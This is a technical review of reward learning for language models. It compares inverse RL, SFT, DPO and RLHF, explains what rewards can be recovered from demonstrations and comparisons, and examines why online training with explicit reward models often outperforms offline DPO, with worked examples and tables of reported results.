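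Those who treat the methods as one have a good answer to the argument from data. Demonstrations and comparisons can both be evidence about one reward, through the choice model they share, and Li, Zeng and colleagues derive RLHF and a DPO-type method as special cases of their objective. Developers can also turn demonstrations into comparisons, as SPIN does. *Inverse-RLignment* (2024) treated each demonstration as preferred to a sample from the initial model, and DPO on these pairs beat DPO on an ordinary preference dataset in both tasks tested. SFT on the preferred answers from the preference dataset hardly helped, while SFT on the demonstrations worked well, so the quality of the text may have mattered more than its format.

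The weight w is harder to explain away. If demonstrations and comparisons were equally reliable evidence about one reward, each demonstration would count as much as each comparison. The 7-billion-parameter experiment had more than three times as many demonstrations as comparisons, so w would be above 3. The best of the three values tested for the simpler method was more than 30,000 times smaller than that.

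## How much of a reward can be recovered from behaviour or comparisons

Treating demonstrations and comparisons as evidence about one reward makes sense only if enough evidence would determine that reward. Even unlimited data from people who behave exactly as the models assume would leave part of the reward undetermined. This matters for the claim that a policy contains a reward, because a policy is compatible with many rewards.

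### One free number for each state

Suppose an agent is soft-optimal with an entropy bonus, and we know its policy, its discount γ, its environment and β. Cao and colleagues prove that we can pick any function V of the state, and the reward

r(s, a) = β log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)]

will explain the policy perfectly. To check this, add γ E[V(s′)] to both sides. The left side becomes the soft Q-function, so Q(s, a) = β log π(a|s) + V(s). The soft value is then

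β log Σ exp( Q(s, a)/β ) = V(s) + β log Σ π(a|s) = V(s)

because the probabilities sum to 1. Whatever V we picked is the correct soft value for the reward we built from it.

Counting unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find, but the policy gives only n(k − 1) independent probabilities, so one number per state remains free. Setting V to zero everywhere gives r = β log π, the reward that most of the equivalences use. An agent with this reward has no reason to plan ahead, since every state has the same value. Jeon and colleagues show that other regularisers leave the same freedom, though they do not prove that it is the only freedom left.

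*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies which changes to a reward leave each kind of data unchanged. Soft-optimal behaviour determines the reward up to potential shaping and, where outcomes are random, up to moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the average. For example, a ticket that pays 10 half the time and nothing otherwise looks the same as one that always pays 5. Neither change affects which policy is best, so the ambiguity is harmless while the environment stays the same.

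### Dividing an answer's reward among its tokens

In text generation, all the V terms along an answer cancel except the prompt's, as they did for SFT and DPO. The policy therefore determines each answer's total reward up to one constant per prompt, but not how that total is divided among the tokens. The table shows three ways to divide it in the two-token example, where B and C share a first token. With the KL penalty and β = 1, π* is the soft-optimal policy for all three.

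| Token | Reward at the end only | Log-ratios | Another division |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1.027 | 0 |
| First token of B and C | 0 | 0.496 | 1.5 |
| Second token of B | 1 | −0.523 | −0.5 |
| Second token of C | 2 | 0.477 | 0.5 |

Standard RLHF uses the end-only division, as *S2T-RLHF* (2026) describes, while DPO uses the log-ratios.

Comparisons of whole answers leave the same ambiguity in the reward as the policy does. The example has four token rewards, but the policy supplies only two independent probabilities and the comparisons only two independent reward differences. Both leave the same two numbers undetermined, so adding demonstrations to comparisons would not recover them. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two kinds of data reduces the ambiguity when each rules out rewards that the other allows, but most of the kinds they examine leave similar ambiguity in a fixed environment.

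Harmless shaping needs a matching discount and, as *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) notes, a potential that is zero at the end. If the potential were 3 after answer B and zero after the others, B would gain 3 in total and become the best answer.

Some methods nevertheless calculate token rewards directly from a language model. *LC-ERD* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the model is soft-optimal and calculates V from its logits. But adding 3 to every logit in one state raises V there by 3 without changing any probability, so these token rewards depend partly on an arbitrary offset. The full method avoids this problem by adding a shaping term that cancels V. This leaves the token's log-probability plus a term for how far the model departs from a consensus of its own successful answers.

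### Data that would settle the division

Cao and colleagues prove that a reward can be recovered up to a constant from the behaviour of two agents that share it, if the agents have different discounts or sufficiently different environments. Suppose one agent in the example does not discount and another uses γ = 0.5. The first picks the shared token 82.1% of the time and the second 68.2%, so their log-odds are 1.523 and 0.762. Each log-odds value equals the difference in immediate reward between the shared token and A, plus γ times the soft value after the shared token. Solving the two equations gives a soft value of 1.523 and an immediate difference of zero, both of which are correct. Only the overall level of the two first-token rewards stays unknown, because text never returns to its prompt and so no decision depends on that level.

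This requires precise data. With discounts of 1 and 0.99, the two log-odds would differ by only 0.015, and a measurement error of 0.01 would shift the estimated soft value by 1. A bigger obstacle is that text has no obvious second environment, because appending a token always has the same effect and nobody has a collection of text by writers with the same aims and a known, different discount. Cao and colleagues also show that one environment can be enough if an agent revisits the same states with different amounts of time left, but a text never revisits a state because each token makes it longer.

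Comparisons of fragments could recover more of the reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that, under the Bradley-Terry model, comparing every possible fragment determines the reward of every possible step exactly, including its level. But people would have to judge whether the shared token is better than no text at all while ignoring everything that might follow it, and probably nobody reads unfinished text that way.

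### The scale of the reward

A policy determines only the ratio r/β. Rewards of (0, 1, 2) with β = 1 and rewards of (0, 2, 4) with β = 2 both give π* = (0.179, 0.292, 0.529), so nobody can distinguish the two cases by observing behaviour.

The missing scale often does not matter, because doubling every reward does not change which of two policies earns more. It does matter when a developer adds another reward. Suppose the true rewards for answers A, B and C are (0, 2, 4), but we assume β = 1 and infer (0, 1, 2). If the developer then adds 3 to the reward for A, the true totals are (3, 2, 4) and C is best, but the inferred totals are (3, 1, 2) and A appears best.

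Comparisons solve this only by assuming how noisy people's choices are. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an 88.1% preference for C over A implies a reward difference of 2. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) spells out that this model adds random noise of a fixed size to each reward and has people choose the larger sum. The unit of reward is the size of this noise. If people were twice as noisy, the same 88.1% would imply a difference of 4. DPO would train the same policy, which would now be optimal for rewards of (0, 2, 4) with β = 2.

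A judge who never made mistakes would tell us less about the rewards than one who sometimes does. Such a judge would always choose C over B and B over A, whether the rewards for A, B and C were 0, 1 and 2 or 0, 1 and 100. Skalse and colleagues explain that noisy choices reveal the size of a difference because the judge makes more mistakes when two rewards are close. This depends on the exact form of the noise and on seeing many judgements of each pair.

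The noise may also vary from answer to answer, since people disagree about some answers more than others. Fang and colleagues analyse a model that gives each answer its own average reward r and spread s:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = Φ( (r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Doubling every r and every s leaves the probabilities unchanged, so learning the noise level loses the scale again. Their remedy is to collect two extra labels per answer, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one. With thresholds at 0 and 2, an answer that passes the low one 97.7% of the time and the high one 50% of the time has r = 2 and s = 1. If it passed the low threshold only 84.1% of the time, r would still be 2 but s would also be 2.

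Two thresholds are provably enough, but they rely on a scale brought in from outside. Fang and colleagues take the labels from the scores of another reward model or a language model judge, so the new reward takes its units from those scores.

### When people are not soft-optimal

Real people deviate from the model of behaviour that this section has assumed so far. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review evidence that people discount the future in a different pattern from the one IRL assumes and often care about risk. Human data also differ detectably from data simulated with the standard models.

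Text is also written by many people, whose rewards can differ. Suppose half of the writers have rewards of (4, 3, 0) for A, B and C, and the other half have (0, 3, 4). Each writer is soft-optimal with an entropy bonus and β = 1. Together they write A and C 36.7% of the time each and B 26.5% of the time. The inferred reward, log π, therefore ranks B lowest, although B's average reward across the writers is 3 and the average for A and C is 2.

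If the same people compared answers, they would choose B over A 61.1% of the time, and B over C equally often, so a Bradley-Terry fit would rank B first. Demonstrations and comparisons carry the same information about the reward when every assumption holds, but here they lead to opposite rankings of B. The algebra therefore justifies treating IRL and preference learning as the same method only if the assumptions also hold.

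A reward inferred from behaviour can be badly wrong even when the assumptions used to infer it are only slightly wrong. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proves that the soft-optimal model guarantees the correct ranking of policies only if its only mistake is the entropy coefficient. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the error in the inferred reward on a scale from 0, where the true and inferred rewards rank all policies identically, to 1. An arbitrarily small error in the observed policy can produce a reward error close to 1. Any mistake about the discount or the dynamics, however slight, can produce a reward error of about 0.5, at which point the two rewards are nearly unrelated.

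These are worst cases, as a small example shows. Rewards of (0, 0.001, 0.002) and (0.002, 0.001, 0) rank the answers in opposite orders, yet their soft-optimal policies at β = 1 differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A tiny error can therefore lead to inferring the wrong one of these rewards, but the mistake lowers the reward obtained by at most 0.002. It still counts as a complete failure under the measure, which ignores scale.

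The discount result follows from the free function V. Suppose the true discount is 0.9 and we assume 1. If the reward we infer gives a soft value of 100 after the shared token, then using it with the correct discount undervalues that token by 10. With a soft value of 1.5, the error is 0.15. The theorem allows any V, but an algorithm that prefers small rewards would be unlikely to choose one that gives 100. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards can avoid some of the failures, provided the true reward is still among them. They also cite experiments in which a more accurate model of human behaviour reduced the error in the inferred reward. For plain text, the discount and dynamics are known, so the main worry is errors in the model of the writer.

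Trying to learn both how people choose and what they want can lead to degenerate solutions. For example, someone who gives C 52.9% of the time could be seeking rewards of (0, 1, 2) or avoiding rewards of (0, −1, −2). Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a preference for simple explanations does not prevent such solutions.

### Comparing regret instead of reward

One specific mistake would be to assume that people add up the reward they have seen. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, argue that people judge unfinished work by imagining how it will continue and what the writer could have done instead. Half of a maths solution has earned nothing yet, but a reader still prefers the half that is heading towards the right answer. They therefore replace reward with regret:

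regret(s, a) = V*(s) − Q^μ(s, a)

V*(s) is the soft value of state s under the best policy. Q^μ(s, a) is the expected reward, minus later KL penalties, from taking action a in state s and then following a policy μ. If μ is the best policy, negative regret equals β log(π*/π_ref), so people are reporting exactly this log-ratio.

For whole answers to the same prompt, this changes nothing when μ is the best policy. Total reward and total negative regret differ by V*(s_0), which cancels when two answers are compared, so the DPO loss stays the same. With partial answers, someone who adds up reward would be indifferent between A and the shared first token, since both have earned zero, but someone who compares regret would prefer the shared token 82.1% of the time, because it leads to better answers.

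A learner that treated this preference as reward would give the shared token an extra reward of 1.523. If it then added the true rewards of 1 and 2 for the endings, it would count the later reward twice, and its optimal policy would give A a probability of 0.045 instead of 0.179. Kim and colleagues identify a similar confusion in a common way of labelling the steps of maths solutions. Developers complete the solution from each step many times and use the success rate as that step's reward, even though the rate already includes the value of what comes next.

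Regret also has the advantage of being unaffected by shaping, which changes V* and Q^μ by the same amount. Given β, π_ref and μ = π*, a policy determines the regret of each token, though not its reward. But this invariance makes the reward harder to recover, because comparisons of fragments reveal nothing about how reward is divided among tokens if people compare regret. They would reveal the division if people compared total reward.

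The regret model has its own unknown, which is how people imagine the answer continuing. If they expect the reference policy to finish it, their preference for the shared token falls from 82.1% to 80.2%. Kim and colleagues assume that μ is the policy that produced the text, but a reader may have no idea how that policy would continue. They report better results on maths and human-preference benchmarks, which are more direct evidence for the training method than for its account of how people judge.

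### Reusing the reward in a new setting

If a developer trains another network on the same prompts with the same β, only the differences in reward between whole answers matter. An explicit reward model and DPO's log-ratios both supply these differences, so they remain interchangeable under the Bradley-Terry model. Moving to new prompts is also safe in theory, because Skalse and Abate show in the 2022 paper that a reward which ranks policies correctly still does so when only the starting states change. However, they assume that the data cover every state, and a new prompt is a state that nobody has demonstrated or judged, so the reward there depends on how the network generalises.

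Adding a second reward to a recovered one requires knowing the recovered reward's scale. Comparisons determine that scale in units of the noise in human choices. Demonstrations determine it only if the demonstrator's β is known, which it isn't for a reference policy.

How the reward is divided among tokens matters when the dynamics change. Suppose a new length limit cuts some answers off after the shared token. If the reward comes only at the end, a cut-off answer earns 0 and a finished B earns 1. If the reward is divided by log-ratios, the cut-off answer earns 0.496 and B earns −0.027, so training would favour stopping early over finishing with B. Both divisions fitted the original data perfectly. Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger result for rewards that can depend on the next state. Where an action's outcomes have changed, the original data place no limit on its inferred average reward.

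Plain text rarely changes in this way, but a model that uses tools gets varying results, and the software it relies on gets updated. Residual Q-learning and rewards read from an SFT model's logits then lose their guarantees. A developer who needs to score cut-off answers would do better to collect comparisons that include them.

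## Whether equivalent objectives train equally good models

Under the assumptions of Swamy and colleagues' theorems, RLHF and DPO have the same optimum, yet RLHF usually trains the better model. This is puzzling when both methods use the same comparisons. RLHF's reward model learns only from those comparisons, and sampling new answers from the policy adds no human judgements. By the data processing inequality, processing the data can lose information about people's preferences but cannot add any.

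Researchers usually treat this question as a contrast between offline and online training. Offline training, such as ordinary DPO, fits the policy to a fixed dataset. In online training, the policy generates new answers and a reward model scores them.

### One optimiser and one dataset

Swamy and colleagues compared offline and online DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Offline DPO trained the policy on about 93,000 human comparisons. For online DPO, they first fitted an explicit reward model to the same comparisons, starting from the same SFT checkpoint and adding one linear layer to output the score. They then sampled 25 summaries per post from the policy, ranked them with the reward model, and ran DPO on the best and worst. The two runs used the same hyperparameters and differed only in their training pairs, whereas earlier comparisons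 had often set DPO against PPO, which also changes the optimiser.

This is a mild form of online training, because all the summaries were sampled once at the start instead of continuously. The online version still did better across three training seeds, with GPT-4o judging summaries of 600 posts. Its win rate stayed 10 to 12 points higher when the amount of preference data varied.

Both versions took the same number of training steps from the SFT model, so extra training does not explain the gap. A round of online DPO also improved a model already trained with offline DPO, and helped more than a second pass over the original data. It even improved the combined objective of fitting the comparisons while staying close to the reference policy, so offline training had not reached the optimum that the theorems assume.

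### Five explanations and their tests

Feedback on a model's own answers may be more useful than feedback on someone else's. Swamy and colleagues object that this feedback comes from a reward model trained on the old data, and that one could in principle calculate the optimal policy from the reward without sampling. Their second point shows that fresh samples are unnecessary in theory, but leaves open whether they help a real optimiser.

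Another possibility is that DPO regularises poorly, because it constrains the policy only on answers in the dataset. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes to the gap but doubt that it explains all of it, because adding an explicit reverse KL penalty to DPO does not fully close the gap, and some methods with no reference policy do well on benchmarks. They also point out that both of their runs used the same regulariser. This argument is weaker, because the online run applied it to the policy's own answers, where regularisation matters most.

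Redundant samples might also make optimisation easier, just as filling in more squares makes a sudoku easier even when it already has only one solution. In a test of this idea, adding posts from the SFT dataset to the online run nearly tripled its training data but barely changed the win rate.

Explicit reward models often train on more varied data than policies do, so they may be better at using it. To test this, Swamy and colleagues built a narrow dataset in which every summary came from the SFT model and GPT-4o chose the winners. A round of online DPO still improved the offline DPO model. But online DPO starting from the SFT model only matched offline DPO, whose training data now also came from the SFT model. This second result gives some support to an explanation they had rejected on theoretical grounds, that the model's own samples are valuable in themselves.

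Finally, explicit reward models might generalise better. The team compared three kinds of reward model: an explicit one, DPO's implicit one, and an implicit one with no reference policy. The explicit model was best at predicting held-out human comparisons, and DPO's was worst. The order was the same when they used each model to pick the best of N summaries, for large enough N. But the difference appears even on data that resemble the training data, so it needs a separate explanation.

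### A reward that is simpler than its policy

Swamy and colleagues answer that a reward is often simpler to learn than the policy that maximises it. In a maze, the reward only has to check that a path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, whereas the policy has to pick the right direction in every cell. If neural networks need fewer examples to learn simpler functions, RLHF will first find a simple reward and then search only the policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while DPO searches all policies. Swamy and colleagues prove that, if the networks can represent the relevant solutions exactly, RLHF finds the policy in this smaller set that best fits the comparisons.

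This can be consistent with the one-to-one correspondence between rewards and policies, because one direction is harder to compute than the other. Recovering the reward from a soft-optimal policy takes only a logarithm, but finding the policy from the reward means solving a reinforcement learning problem, because the policy's logits are soft Q-values.

In the two-token example, B and C share a first token, which has a reward of 0 but a residual Q-value of 1.523. If the reference policy gave the two endings equal probability, the reward would stay at 0 and the Q-value would rise to 1.620. DPO has to learn such values for every partial answer, which an explicit reward model doesn't need to do.

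A reward model much smaller than the policy was almost as good at choosing the best of N summaries as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one was no better. This is some evidence that the reward is simple, but the same result would occur if noise in the human judgements limited every reward model equally. It also does not show that the policy is hard to learn.

The better tests are two tasks on which the theory predicts no advantage for online training:

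- **Two-word summaries.** With so few tokens there is little to plan, so the policy should be about as easy to learn as the reward. Online DPO raised the offline model's win rate by about one point at most.
- **ROUGE-L.** This score counts how many words of a human-written summary appear, in order, in the model's summary. Calculating it requires knowing the human summary, and anyone who knew that could simply copy it. Online DPO brought no improvement, although a second pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly, so the model had not reached its limit.

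Both results came out as predicted. The ROUGE-L result does less to distinguish between the explanations than it seems to, because the reward model scores a new post without access to the human summary. If it predicts ROUGE-L badly for that reason, its rankings will not help, whichever explanation is right.

The theory also predicts that the gap will disappear with unlimited data. Swamy and colleagues saw no sign of it narrowing as they added data, and concluded that the dataset was probably far too small to determine the best policy.

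### When the networks cannot represent the optimum

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that when one of the networks is too limited, the better method depends on which one, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

| | Policy network can represent π* | Policy network cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward model can represent the true reward** | RLHF and DPO are equal | RLHF is at least as good |
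| **Reward model cannot** | DPO is at least as good | Either can be better |

Suppose the policy network in the running example has to give A and B the same probability. With the correct reward and β = 1, RLHF finds the best available policy, (0.232, 0.232, 0.536). If people compare all pairs equally often, DPO finds (0.239, 0.239, 0.522). DPO chooses the policy whose log-ratios best predict people's choices, which differs from maximising the penalised reward when no available policy can predict those choices perfectly. The loss in penalised reward is tiny here, but it does not shrink with more data.

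Shi and colleagues then consider limited data, using a task with two-token answers in which d features describe an answer but only k of them affect the reward. With n comparisons, the error of an explicit reward model can shrink as k log(d)/n. The error of DPO's implicit reward shrinks only as d/n, because the Q-values mix the reward with the reference policy and may depend on every feature. If d = 1,000 and k = 10, the numerators are 69 and 1,000. This makes precise the claim that the reward is simpler, but it relies on an estimator designed for rewards that depend on few features, and developers don't normally train reward models that way.

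Their experiments with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model agree with the theory. RLHF did better when they froze half of the policy's layers, and DPO did better when they froze most of the reward model's. Explicit reward models pulled ahead of implicit ones as the number of comparisons fell from 9,000 to 1,000.

### Ranking answers without being able to write them

A related argument is that implicit reward models rank answers less accurately because they must learn to generate good answers as well as recognise them. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, dispute this. They trained implicit and explicit reward models, both starting from the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Checking a route is easy, but computer scientists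 believe finding one is hard in general.

Both kinds of model ranked every training pair correctly. On new graphs, the implicit models had an accuracy of 0.993 and the explicit ones 0.980. Yet the implicit models, which can also generate text, produced no correct cycles, even for the graphs they had trained on.

This is possible because an implicit reward measures how much an answer's probability has changed since the start of training. Suppose the reference policy writes a correct cycle once in a billion attempts, and the implicit reward of every correct answer is 2 higher than that of every incorrect one. With β = 1, training has made correct answers only e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely relative to incorrect ones, so the model would still almost never write a correct cycle. Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

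The argument weakens when β is small. At β = 0.1, the same difference in reward requires a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million, and the model would write a correct cycle about a third of the time. An implicit reward model can therefore rank answers without being able to generate them, but it may need that ability if it also has to get the size of the reward differences right.

### Reliance on surface wording

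Razin and colleagues propose instead that implicit reward models depend too much on the exact words of an answer. Suppose a model learns from a comparison in which "Yes" beats "No", and training changes only its output layer. An explicit reward model scores the network's internal representation of the answer. "Sure" has a similar representation to "Yes", so its score should rise too. In an implicit reward model, the same training step changes only the logits of "Yes" and "No". The probabilities of "Sure" and "Nope" change by the same factor, so their implicit rewards stay equal and the model has not learned which is better.

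In a simple test, the models learned to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed. The researchers wrote four answers of each kind for training and then paraphrased them. Explicit models ranked every paraphrased pair correctly. Implicit models got only about 2% right, far worse than guessing, so training had taught them to prefer the wrong paraphrases.

They also trained six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on two ordinary preference datasets. The table shows the average accuracy of the resulting reward models.

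| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar answers | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrases and translations into French and Spanish | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Similar answers | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths answers from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

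The maths results support the explanation well, since the implicit models fell to chance on a new set of maths answers while the explicit ones stayed almost perfect. The chat results are less clear. Paraphrasing and translation lowered the explicit models' scores by 8.7 points and the implicit models' by only 4.4, so the gap narrowed. Razin and colleagues point out that the ordinary test answers already differ in wording from the training answers. That could explain why there is a gap on the ordinary test answers, but not why it is larger there than on the paraphrased and translated ones.

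Explicit models do not always generalise better. After training on chat, the implicit models were almost 10 points more accurate on maths and code. Razin and colleagues leave explaining this to future work.

Experiments ruled out two simpler causes. Explicit models kept their advantage when trained on the representations of every token instead of only the last, and removing the reference policy from the implicit reward did not close the gap.

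### Where the two accounts conflict

Researchers disagree about why implicit reward models rank answers less accurately on held-out comparisons. Swamy and colleagues attribute this to the more complex function these models have to learn. The Hamiltonian cycle test shows that an implicit model does not necessarily rank worse when generating an answer is much harder than checking one. But the test is a single artificial task, and it does not measure how many human comparisons each kind of model needs, which is what the complexity argument is about.

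The accounts also differ on very short answers. Swamy and colleagues expect a separate reward model to lose its advantage when an answer is a single token. Razin and colleagues prove that, with fixed internal representations, an implicit model's accuracy stays at 50% on one-token answers whose tokens never appeared in training, while an explicit model can do much better. The results on two-word summaries fit the complexity account better, but they aren't decisive because a large dataset leaves few words unseen.

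On ROUGE-L the accounts agree. The score rewards exact words, so a model that relies on exact words is at no disadvantage.

The accounts are also compatible on why RLHF trains better policies than DPO. Razin and colleagues accept that the difference between checking and generating may contribute, and suggest that reliance on surface wording is another cause. A model that recognises 99.3% of cycles but writes none is good as a reward model but useless for generating cycles. Reinforcement learning would not easily fix this, because there is no success to reinforce if the policy never produces a correct cycle.

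### Separating the reward model from the fresh samples

Online training makes two changes at once, having the policy learn from its own answers and using an explicit reward model to label them. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) separate these changes in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. A larger reward model stood in for the human judge, labelling the training data and scoring the results. The online versions ran for three rounds, each with new answers to a third of the prompts.

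| Training | Source of labels | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Original comparisons | 63.26% |
| Offline, with distillation | Original comparisons and explicit reward model | 67.95% |
| Online DPO | Implicit reward model | 66.76% |
| Online DPO | Explicit reward model | 72.69% |
| Online, with distillation | Explicit reward model | 74.25% |

Online DPO with an explicit reward model scored 9.43 points higher than offline DPO. With an implicit reward model as the labeller, the gain was only 3.50 points, so fresh samples seem to help, but the explicit reward model accounts for most of the difference.

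In the rows with distillation, the policy learns from the probabilities that the reward model assigns to each choice. A label records only that people chose C over A, while the reward model can estimate that they would do so 88% of the time. Distillation closed half the gap without any new answers. This is hard to explain if online training works mainly through fresh samples, but it fits the view that an explicit reward model extracts more information from the same comparisons.

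However, the set-up favours explicit reward models because the simulated judge was also a Bradley-Terry reward model. The explicit model only had to learn a function of the same form as its own.

Zhang and colleagues offer another reason why explicit models might learn better. When they assigned preference labels at random, a 1.4-billion-parameter implicit model memorised them almost perfectly in three epochs, while the explicit model stayed at chance. They attribute this to the output layer, which has about 103 million parameters in the implicit model and 2,000 in the explicit one. But both models share the same remaining architecture, with more than a billion parameters, so an explicit model could probably memorise the labels too if it trained for longer or at a higher learning rate. The experiment shows that implicit models memorise noise more readily, which is a disadvantage when human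 judgements are noisy.

### When online training loses its advantage

Very noisy labels can reverse online DPO's advantage over offline DPO. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 30% of the preferences, online DPO still won 54.40% of its comparisons, against 49.13% for offline DPO. When they flipped 45%, which makes the labels only slightly better than random, offline DPO won 37.62% and online DPO 11.33%. The online policy also got worse from one round to the next, as it kept learning from a bad reward model.

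Online training can also do worse than offline training when both use the same reward model. *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, used an existing reward model to label answers for EuroLLM, a 9-billion-parameter model. On Danish tasks, offline DPO improved the average score by about 0.6 and kept the gain, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of the starting model. The paper attributes this to online training repeatedly optimising against the reward model's biases, whereas offline training uses its labels only once. The result covers a single model and language, but it fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that much of online training's usual advantage comes from the reward model, since both methods shared one here.

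Sampling does add information when every new answer receives a correct label. *Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) trained models to pick the one fully correct program from a list of two to five. The researchers had already run the programs, so they could check every choice without a learned reward model. Online training with GRPO had an advantage over offline DPO that shrank as the models grew from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The two methods use different algorithms, so sampling may not account for the whole difference. At 14 billion parameters, offline DPO was competitive with the full online method and used less than a fifth of the compute.

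## What happens when a policy's log-probabilities are used as a reward

If log π_ref is a reward for whatever the reference policy learned to do, adding it to a new reward should preserve the old skill. Training further on log π_ref alone might even improve that skill. Researchers have tried both methods on simulated robots and language models, with mixed results.

### Keeping an old skill while learning a new one

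*Residual Policy Gradient* tested the idea on three robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Each robot already had a policy for running forwards and was trained further to meet an additional requirement. The half-cheetah had to limit the angle of a hind-leg joint, as if the joint's motor were broken. The hopper had to jump higher, and the ant had to move sideways as well as forwards.

The table shows the total of the old and new rewards. Only the policy in the last row trained on both. The three policies above it started from the prior policy and trained on the new reward, either alone or with log π_ref in place of the old one.

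| Policy | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior policy, untouched | 5,357 ± 378 | 5,134 ± 33 | 4,875 ± 589 |
| New reward only | −1,314 ± 252 | 3,715 ± 7 | 4,341 ± 1,465 |
| New reward with KL penalty | 5,419 ± 150 | 3,864 ± 50 | 4,019 ± 1,103 |
| New reward, separate weights on log π_ref and entropy | 5,488 ± 76 | 4,401 ± 505 | 5,568 ± 852 |
| Both rewards known | 5,556 ± 58 | 5,143 ± 35 | 6,185 ± 1,142 |

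The figures are means and standard deviations over 500 test episodes, using the best checkpoints from five training seeds. This selection makes the results in every row look better than those of a typical run. For example, when the prior policies were first trained, the ant averaged 3,846 over all seeds, while the best result was 4,581.

The half-cheetah experiment gives the clearest support for the reward view. With log π_ref, the robot bent the joint less and kept almost all of its speed, but it stopped running when the term was left out.

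The ant result is harder to explain. The KL penalty used the same coefficient as the prior policy's training, so in theory it should have maximised exactly the old reward plus the new one, but the resulting policy did worse than the unmodified prior policy. The paper attributes this to the theory's assumption of an optimal maximum-entropy prior policy, which real training doesn't produce.

A more specific reason may be the size of the coefficients. The ant's prior policy had an entropy coefficient of 0.0001, at which a soft-optimal policy would make an action worth 0.01 less than another e^100 times less likely. No ordinary network produces probabilities that extreme, so 0.0001 × log π_ref greatly understates the old reward. The version with separate weights used 0.01, 100 times more. The paper did not test a KL penalty of 0.01, so the improvement may have come from the larger weight on log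 π_ref rather than from separating the two weights.

Even the better ant policy got much worse at its old task. Its reward for running forwards fell from 4,581 to 1,341, and its total rose only because it earned 3,933 more for moving sideways. The policy trained on both rewards still earned 3,543 for running forwards.

In the hopper task, both methods ended below the unmodified prior policy. Performance could fall a long way but barely rise, since even knowing both rewards added only 9 points. The paper attributes the result to the task fitting its assumptions especially poorly, and suggests that prior policies need to represent more complex distributions. Its policies used the same amount of randomness in every state, so log π_ref could measure how far an action was from the usual one, but not whether that difference mattered more in some states.

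### A reward from two checkpoints of one model

In language models, researchers have gone further and trained on log-probabilities with no new reward at all. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li and colleagues followed their proof that SFT is a form of IRL with a method called Dense-Path REINFORCE. They fine-tuned four pretrained models on 100,000 demonstrations and saved a checkpoint halfway through. Each token then earned the reward

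log π_final(a|s) − log π_half(a|s)

REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm, raised or lowered the probability of each sampled token according to the total reward from that token onwards. Training used the same prompts as before, with KL regularisation.

GPT-4o compared the results with the SFT model's on three sets of prompts, and a tie counted as half a win. In the last column, the reward was log π_final alone.

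| Base model | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | LIMA | Average | Average with log π_final alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.6% | 62.5% | 62.7% | 61.9% | 47.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57.3% | 55.2% | 59.8% | 57.4% | 45.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 61.0% | 60.7% | 59.3% | 60.3% | 42.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 66.7% | 58.9% | 66.8% | 64.1% | 49.2% |

The log-ratio reward raised scores by 0.2 to 0.5 on a fourth benchmark, MT-Bench, which scores answers from 1 to 10. SPIN, using the same demonstrations, won between 51.4% and 58.7% of its comparisons with the SFT model. The log-ratio reward did better than SPIN in every case.

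The timing of the reward also affected the results. Giving the whole log-ratio at the end of the answer, rather than token by token, lowered Mistral's win rates to between 46.6% and 49.8%. Apart from details such as clipping, the two versions have the same average gradient, because rewards given before a token do not depend on the choice of that token. Their gradients differ in noise, so this is another case where equivalent objectives trained models of different quality.

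### Rewards read from logits

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, make a stronger claim: any model trained to predict the next token already contains a general-purpose reward model. As in the proof about SFT, they treat its logits as soft Q-values, so for a whole answer

total reward = log π(y) + V(s_0)

with an entropy coefficient of 1. Since V(s_0) is the same for every answer to a prompt, the better of two answers is simply the one that the model finds more probable.

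With the log-probability rule, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 70.2% on RM-Bench without any extra training, about the same as the best of four purpose-built reward models (70.1%). RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can pick the better of two answers. The rule's scores were highest on safety (91.2%) and chat (84.7%), but not far above chance on maths (56.7%) and code (53.2%). The result is weak evidence about next-token prediction in particular, because the model had already had preference training, which could have made good answers more probable.

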